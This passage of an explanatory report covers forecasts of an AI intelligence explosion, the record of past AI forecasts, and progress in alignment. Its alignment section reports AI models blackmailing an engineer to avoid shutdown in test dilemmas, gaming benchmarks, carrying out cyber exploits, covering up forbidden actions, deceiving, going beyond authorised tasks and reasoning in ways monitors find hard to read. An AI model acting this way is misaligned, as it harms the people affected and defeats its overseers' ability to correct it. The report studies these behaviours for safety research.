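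The data behind these figures are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect, and calls for experiments to replace them. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies probably have much better data but have not published them.

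In Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (March 2025), Davidson and colleagues estimated a chance of about 50 percent that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. They gave higher chances to two other feedback loops, about 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and about 80 percent for AI that helps to manufacture more of them. Those loops should be slower because factories take time to build.

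The loops can also reinforce one another, so an explosion could still happen if r were slightly below 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy in which research in one sector raises productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. When they automated all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth in their simulation became infinite within six years. They calibrated the model to recent trends in AI progress but describe it as simple, so it is better evidence that weak loops can together cause an explosion than that one would take six years.

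### Limited computing power for experiments

Automated researchers might think of thousands of ideas overnight, but the company still has to test them by training models, which takes chips. Economists describe this with a formula in which research needs both labour (L) and computing power (C), each measured relative to its present level. If the two start out equally important:

pace of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

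The number ρ describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When it is negative, each limits what the other can do. Unlimited labour on today's chips would then raise the pace of research to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level, which is 32 times if ρ is −0.2, four times if it is −0.5, and twice if it is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates a ceiling of about 30 times for ρ = −0.2, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

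With a ceiling of a 30-fold speed-up, ten years of progress would still fit into four months, so the ceiling might not matter until AI had already changed radically, but a ceiling of a twofold speed-up would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how easily research labour and compute can replace each other range from not at all to fairly easily, so nobody can say with confidence which ceiling applies.

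Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. This helps less with algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a model at a time. In the example, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that could run only small tests might discard it.

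Scale also complicates the estimates of r, because companies were buying more chips while they measured their progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match it, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the 2025 scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure applies to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and using it would cut the estimate of r by about a quarter.

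Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. But even a small correction could matter, because an r of 1.07 drops below 1 if it is more than 7 percent too high. Tadepalli's figure may need less correction than others, because it relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, not on training.

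### Tasks that stay unautomated

Research could also slow down because some of it still depends on people. Jones (2025) finds that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli's model puts a limit on how much AI can speed up research while people still do some of the tasks:

maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

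The number σ describes how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. When σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportion. If people still do a tenth of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is 10-fold when σ is 0 and about 370-fold when it is 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value.

This limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, so an explosion can happen before AI does all of them if the human share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizon and from how long the tasks in METR's test take skilled people. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the limit about elevenfold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

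Automating more tasks is not enough either, because if AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Automation advanced fast enough in 85 percent of them, efficiency in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli cautions that the 49 percent reflects only the spread of published evidence and is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

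The estimate for automation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is doubtful for research decisions. A person might choose the next experiment in an afternoon, but recent models have been poor at such choices even when they could write code that would take a person weeks. A shorter horizon on these decisions would make little difference if it doubled just as often, because the calculation uses only the rate of growth. But if research judgement improved much more slowly than coding, people could remain the bottleneck for years.

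### Slow feedback from the physical world

People with long timelines doubt that a SAR would quickly lead to superintelligence, mainly because building it would require data from outside AI research. An AI company might need millions of records of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect.

Davidson looked for strong data bottlenecks in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and is sceptical that they would stop progress from accelerating, although he expects them to slow it down. One reason is that AI could learn more from the same data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists such as Davidson expect researchers to achieve this quickly because humans already show that it is possible, as when a trainee surgeon learns without records of a million operations.

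AI can also practise in simulations. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, and a company could build similar environments for other skills. But chess is unusually well suited to this, because its rules are fixed and the result of each game is clear. To simulate a merger negotiation as accurately, the designers would need to know how real executives respond and which deals turn out well. Even AI that learns efficiently needs some data, and for many jobs nobody has recorded the relevant information.

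These problems seem more likely to delay the later stages than to stop AI research from accelerating, because an AI company can generate data about training models on its own computers. An AI could plausibly become far better than people at mathematics, programming and AI research while still gathering experience in hospitals and factories. It would fall short of superintelligence but could already be dangerous.

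### Training time

A better algorithm often helps only after the company has used it to train a new model. When a − b is 0.3 in the equation, the tenth doubling takes 19 days, but a large training run can last months. If every doubling needs a new run and no run takes less than two months, the ten doublings take 24 months instead of 19. If the minimum is three months, they take 31. Growth also stops accelerating once the doubling time reaches the minimum, although doubling every two or three months would still be very fast.

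The company could respond by shortening its training runs. If its algorithms became eight times as efficient, it could train a model as good as the current one in two weeks instead of four months, but a full-length run would have produced a better model. Some improvements, such as software that makes an existing model cheaper to use or gives it better tools, need no new run. Training time therefore rules out the most sudden intelligence explosions but not one that lasts a year or two.

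### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that current models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful than they looked. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

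Patel's main reason is how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They improved quickly because mathematicians and computers can check whether an answer is right. He thinks much of AI research is similar, since a company can train a model with a new algorithm and measure whether it does better.

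Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, while an AI company can use a method that works even if nobody understands why. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, its central component. Persistent AI systems that connect ideas from neighbouring fields might find many such overlooked combinations.

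In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to readers who objected that AI was still bad at their jobs. He agrees that models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't replace his video editor. He still considers GPT-6 far more generally capable than GPT-3, and he expects AI researchers to make an equal amount of progress in a single year. That forecast is demanding because developers used far more computing power to get from GPT-3 to GPT-6. With a fixed stock of chips, the whole improvement would have to come from better software.

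Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure of progress that models can't game. Patel suggests measuring how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could discover general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one purpose tend to work for others, as happened with the transformer, which its inventors first used for translation.

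Wu's objection still has force. Models gamed Epoch AI's InnovationEval even though it had a clear numerical goal. How well a model predicts unseen text is hard to fake, but it doesn't measure what models learn later in training. And a company can't run the general relativity test thousands of times a day to choose between small changes to an algorithm.

To address where new data would come from, Patel cites a study he funded with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This supports the view that a SAR could keep improving pretraining. It is weaker evidence about skills that people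 learn mainly by doing a job, because the study examined how well models learn from text.

### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel (2026), they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

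Erdil traced the disagreement to whether a software-only explosion is likely. In such an explosion, AI systems would keep improving AI through many factors of ten by using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more efficiently, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. He did not think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

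Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He thinks automated researchers would fairly quickly overcome limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data, leaving AI that could learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. Erdil doubts that they could make such large gains without more data and chips.

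Kokotajlo's forecast allows little time for delays. If a company automated its research at the end of 2027, its software would double only four times by the end of 2028, even at the pace in the fastest row of the earlier table. That 16-fold gain equals about two and a half years of progress at the older rate of threefold a year. It might be enough if a SAR is already close to matching experts in other fields. Otherwise the company would have to automate its research earlier in 2027 or start with faster doublings.

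The published estimates of r don't clearly favour either Erdil or Kokotajlo. They make Erdil's 10 to 20 percent look low if it is read only as the probability that the loop can sustain itself, but he was also allowing for the time it takes to automate research and for how far the loop would have to run. They agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and that even the lower one was high enough to require a serious plan.

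### Alexander's estimate of the gap

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the delay directly instead of relying on one model of the feedback loop. He defines a "superhuman gap" that starts when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. A different system could lead in each field. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will last less than one year, a 50 percent chance of less than four years, and a 75 percent chance of less than ten.

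Alexander argues that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from first beating professionals to beating everyone. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time to superintelligence, but he calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody has seen what happens when a company has far more research talent than computing power. He can imagine progress stalling or speeding up sharply.

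Several things could make this transition take longer. Most training data comes from people, so reaching human level may be easier for AI than passing it. Alexander expects computing power to become scarce around 2028. An AI that beats experts in a contest may still make absurd mistakes that no genius would, and would then need a wider set of skills before it could replace one.

His gap starts at a different point from the forecasts based on a SAR. An AI company could automate its own research while AI still couldn't do most other knowledge work. The time from a SAR to superhuman AI would then include both the wait for AI that can do that work and the superhuman gap. But the SAR would be working throughout that wait, so the superhuman gap might be short.

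Alexander separately estimates how long it will take until AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year, if people gave it control of laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will reach this point less than two years after it can do most knowledge work, a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten years, and a 75 percent chance that it will take less than fifty. These times are much longer because inventors usually need many people to use one generation of technology before they can see how to build the next one. If each generation took more than a year to spread, even a very intelligent system couldn't produce a century's worth of them in a year.

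## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and anyone who read their "within six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

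### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Todd compared each forecast with what happened. For the five formal forecasts he made in August 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he also checked whether the result fell inside the range he had given. Three are inside his range so far, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was too low. He expected the best AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had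 passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is the only question on which Todd may prove too optimistic, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion.

These misses have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Anyone who did this would have predicted progress that was too slow on almost every question, so a dozen such misses are closer to one mistake than to twelve. The record might have looked quite different if progress had slowed again.

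The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by December 2027, because he expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

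Some forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. Its FrontierMath forecast was far more accurate than that of the panel Todd joined, where most members expected less than 32 percent a year later. The choice of forecasters can therefore affect accuracy more than how far ahead they are forecasting.

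A good general forecasting record has not helped much in predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Respondents underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress most.

Company leaders' forecasts do worse when they are scored by deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled forecasts as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and it scores a forecast that comes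 true three months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd's method is more useful for planning because it measures the delay.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gave numbers for specific months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its 2025 predictions by estimating a "pace of progress" for each. If progress that takes six months in the scenario took twelve in reality, the pace would be 50 percent.

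They then combined the results by category and got between 58 and 66 percent, which they summarised as roughly 65 percent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered that a worse indicator. Individual results varied a good deal:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent.
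- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario. OpenAI's was at that level in October.
- METR's time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

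In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75 percent as more data came in, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. Some of that rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which they had done by August. These included the prediction for SWE-bench Verified, on which progress had been slow.

Uplift was far behind the other measures in August, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted. Uplift is the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion and the hardest to observe, so a single overall percentage hides a lot of uncertainty.

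The scenario's political predictions did worse. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power, but this had not happened. The forecasters' largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the forecasters had made themselves choose specific details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs acquire. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecast as a whole.

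Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is not close to the pace in *AI 2027*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he calculates that the tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time were more than 100 times longer in the scenario than inside either company. The scenario's curve was based on METR's coding tasks, which are tidier than everyday research, so the comparison doesn't show that *AI 2027* got that trend wrong. It does suggest that the trend overstates how much of a company's real work AI can take over.

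### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its forecasters' median dates for AGI, by which they now mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 dates below are calculated using the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
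|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the forecasters gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, so some of their medians now fall before 2028 and others fall later.

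Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had a median of 2027 when they published the scenario. In early 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared 2027, the year the authors had originally considered most likely, with the later dates from their new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. They should have compared the old medians with the new ones. Since publication, Kokotajlo's had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. Mistaking 2027 for a median is understandable, because it was Kokotajlo's median while the team was writing, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication. Some of the articles also attributed a date based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo.

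In 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, partly because they corrected their model. In 2026, they moved them earlier, first because coding agents had improved faster than expected and then because of METR's assessment.

The forecasters also influenced one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. He moved it to the end of 2029 just after discussing timelines with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had lengthened his own. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 move to 2035 partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

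### Older predictions

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions since 1950, including two each by Simon and Minsky and six by Elon Musk.

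Nearly all the predictions on that list were too early, as you would expect from a list of missed deadlines. People notice when a predicted year passes, but few keep a record of claims that an ability is fifty years away, which can be wrong only if the ability arrives early. Lifland's 2021 median of 2060 now looks much too late, as does the researchers' date of 2054 for a Millennium Prize problem. In 2022 Lifland acknowledged that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

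Surveys that cover many milestones give a more balanced picture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 milestones, and concluded that overall the scientists had been "just right". By the time of the article, AI could write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well enough to meet the survey's milestones. The same kind of expert can be right on average but decades off on one important question.

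### What a good record says about superintelligence

Benchmarks have a fixed scale and a visible trend, so they are usually easier to forecast than economic effects, which also depend on customers, prices and rival firms. The respondents who were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025 predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a forecasting tournament on Metaculus found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

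Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is modest evidence of skill, because predicting little change is usually right until a large change begins.

Short-range accuracy is even weaker evidence about forecasts of superintelligence. The only forecasts of its arrival that can be scored so far are those whose dates have passed, and they were wrong. The forecasts also depend on whether automated research would keep accelerating and whether its gains would carry over to fields such as medicine or law, which next year's benchmark scores don't test. Two people could therefore agree on every benchmark score for 2027 and still disagree by decades about superintelligence. A good record shows that a forecaster understands the current trend, which matters most for milestones close to it, such as the Automated Coder.

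Company leaders' recent accuracy deserves similar caution, both because they have money at stake and because Todd scored them during a period of unusually fast progress, which favors optimists. His correction turns a six-month forecast into a range of six to eighteen months. The same ratio would turn Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years into a range of two to nine years, but there is no evidence that the ratio holds over such a long period.

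Vague predictions are harder to score. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that only some of the company's statements suggest it considered this more likely than not. The same piece predicted that the forecast would be clearly falsified by mid-2027.

### Is frequent revision a fault?

A forecaster who changes dates several times in two years may be responding properly to news or merely following the mood. Probability theory offers a way to tell, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow:

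probability now = average of possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is

Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40 percent chance by the end of 2027, and a report due next month is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong report would raise the forecast to 55 percent, a weak one has to lower it to 25 percent. If a weak report would instead leave it at 40 percent, the forecast should already be 47.5 percent.

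The same rule limits how much a forecast should move in total. If p is the starting probability, then by the time the question is settled:

expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

One test of whether forecasters overreact to news is to square each change in their probability and add up the squares until the question is resolved. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected total is the starting probability times one minus that probability, or about 0.19 for a forecast that starts at 25 percent. In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to about 15 percent, and one reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, GPT-5. That change adds only about 0.01 to the total. Going from 25 to 75 percent and back would add 0.5, well over twice the expected total. A single forecast can exceed the expected total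 by bad luck, so the test needs many questions. If a forecaster's totals are too high on average, they overreact, and if the totals are too low, they react too slowly.

This test requires the probability that a fixed event happens by a fixed date, and median dates are a poor substitute. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives, a forecaster's median date moves a year later with every year that passes without it, even if the forecaster's view hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestones and, since August 2026, has assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its published forecasts therefore can't determine the result of this test.

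That history looks more like slow reaction than random swings. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Both forecasters then moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, which may explain why he took years to reach his later view. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the reaction to METR's assessment, arguing that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier.

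Tadepalli thinks people changed their forecasts too quickly, and calls their reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". He cites contrary evidence, such as Google DeepMind becoming a leading AI developer again, apparently without having had the best internal models. If AI's help with research were decisive, that recovery would have been harder. A consistent forecaster who moved their predicted date earlier because of METR's assessment should have moved it at least slightly later because of DeepMind's recovery. Forecasters could make such asymmetry easy to detect by writing down, before the next assessment, how much each possible result would change their forecasts.

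## How far has alignment come, and how long would the rest take?

Alignment methods now work fairly well on behaviour that people can test, but nobody has shown that any of them would work on a system far more capable than its testers. Researchers disagree about how hard that step is. Some estimate the odds of success, but they rarely say how many years it would take.

### Why alignment is harder to date than capability

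Alignment lacks two things that a capability forecast needs: a measure that rises fairly steadily and a level at which the milestone counts as reached. AI companies measure how often their models misbehave in tests, but a falling rate may only mean that a model has learned to recognize the tests.

A model that passes every safety test could still fail many times in use. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, a model making a million important decisions a day could fail up to about 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the decisions resemble the tests, which would be false for a deceptively aligned system.

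Researchers also have no agreed standard for when alignment is solved. When OpenAI set itself a deadline for aligning superintelligence, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Scientific agreement can take a long time. Cotra's *Science and speculation* (2026) gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Researchers could find a working alignment method well before the field agreed that it worked, and a company would have to decide in the meantime whether to rely on it.

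Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort, described a similar situation in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). He worried less about systems being badly aligned than about nobody knowing how well aligned they were. A developer wouldn't release a system that everyone agreed was unsafe. But if the system was probably fine and a few experts were still worried, each week of delay might cost the company a billion dollars, and further tests might not settle the question.

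Alignment researchers also can't learn from failure as freely as capability researchers do. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made this point in an interview Tom Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. When a capability experiment produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but a method may work on those systems only because people can still check what the systems do.

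### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023 that a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise didn't cover later purchases, so the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 1 percent of the total after three years.

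The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and then run many copies of it to work out how to align something smarter. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. That left a year for the copies to work out how to align smarter AI. To test its methods, the team would also deliberately train some models to be deceptive, with harmless goals such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and see whether the methods detected them.

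Four years was a target rather than a forecast, and Leike chose it because it seemed ambitious but achievable, and because the results would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. If AI advanced slowly, the project might take longer, but it would also be less urgent. He had only a general answer for what would happen if capable AI arrived on time but alignment wasn't ready. OpenAI would tell the public, then see whether it could get more time or needed a different approach.

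The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20 percent. Leike went to Anthropic, where he has continued to work on automating alignment research.

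Forecasters think OpenAI is very unlikely to meet its deadline. NMorrison's *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (2023), a question on the prediction site Metaculus about an announcement by 30 June 2027, stood at 1 percent in September 2025, with 215 forecasters taking part. This is partly a forecast about OpenAI, which no longer has the team that made the promise. A related Metaculus question is more informative about the field. Its 35 forecasters expected about 41 percent of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 to consider the techniques of the time sufficient, with a range of 22 to 55 percent. That level of agreement would fall short of OpenAI's goal of convincing the field.

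### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Work on today's models will help with superintelligence only if good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

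Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
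| An AI behaving well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations almost identical to those in the tests, and it barely helped. Examples in which the AI also gave good reasons worked much better. The most efficient data, which looked least like the tests, showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 percent.

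This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over, because advising someone in a chat is quite different from acting alone with access to tools. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Such improvements also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

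The same experiments show that a test can make a model look safer than it is. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way.

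Examples of good behaviour also don't fully determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described a different set of intended values for each, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May finding by Kutasov and colleagues that carefully designed training can generalize.

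Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such behaviour is becoming harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning, which will show less as models reason more internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

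If researchers completely understood how models work, they could check a system's aims directly, which would bring alignment closer to having a clear end point. Lindsey's team used to work mainly towards that understanding, but has shifted much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team seems to be counting on a complete understanding in the next few years.

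Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it, which is partly reassuring. But the episode also makes it harder to believe that alignment is improving steadily, and without a steady trend there is no basis for extrapolating how long the rest would take.

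### Can AI do alignment research?

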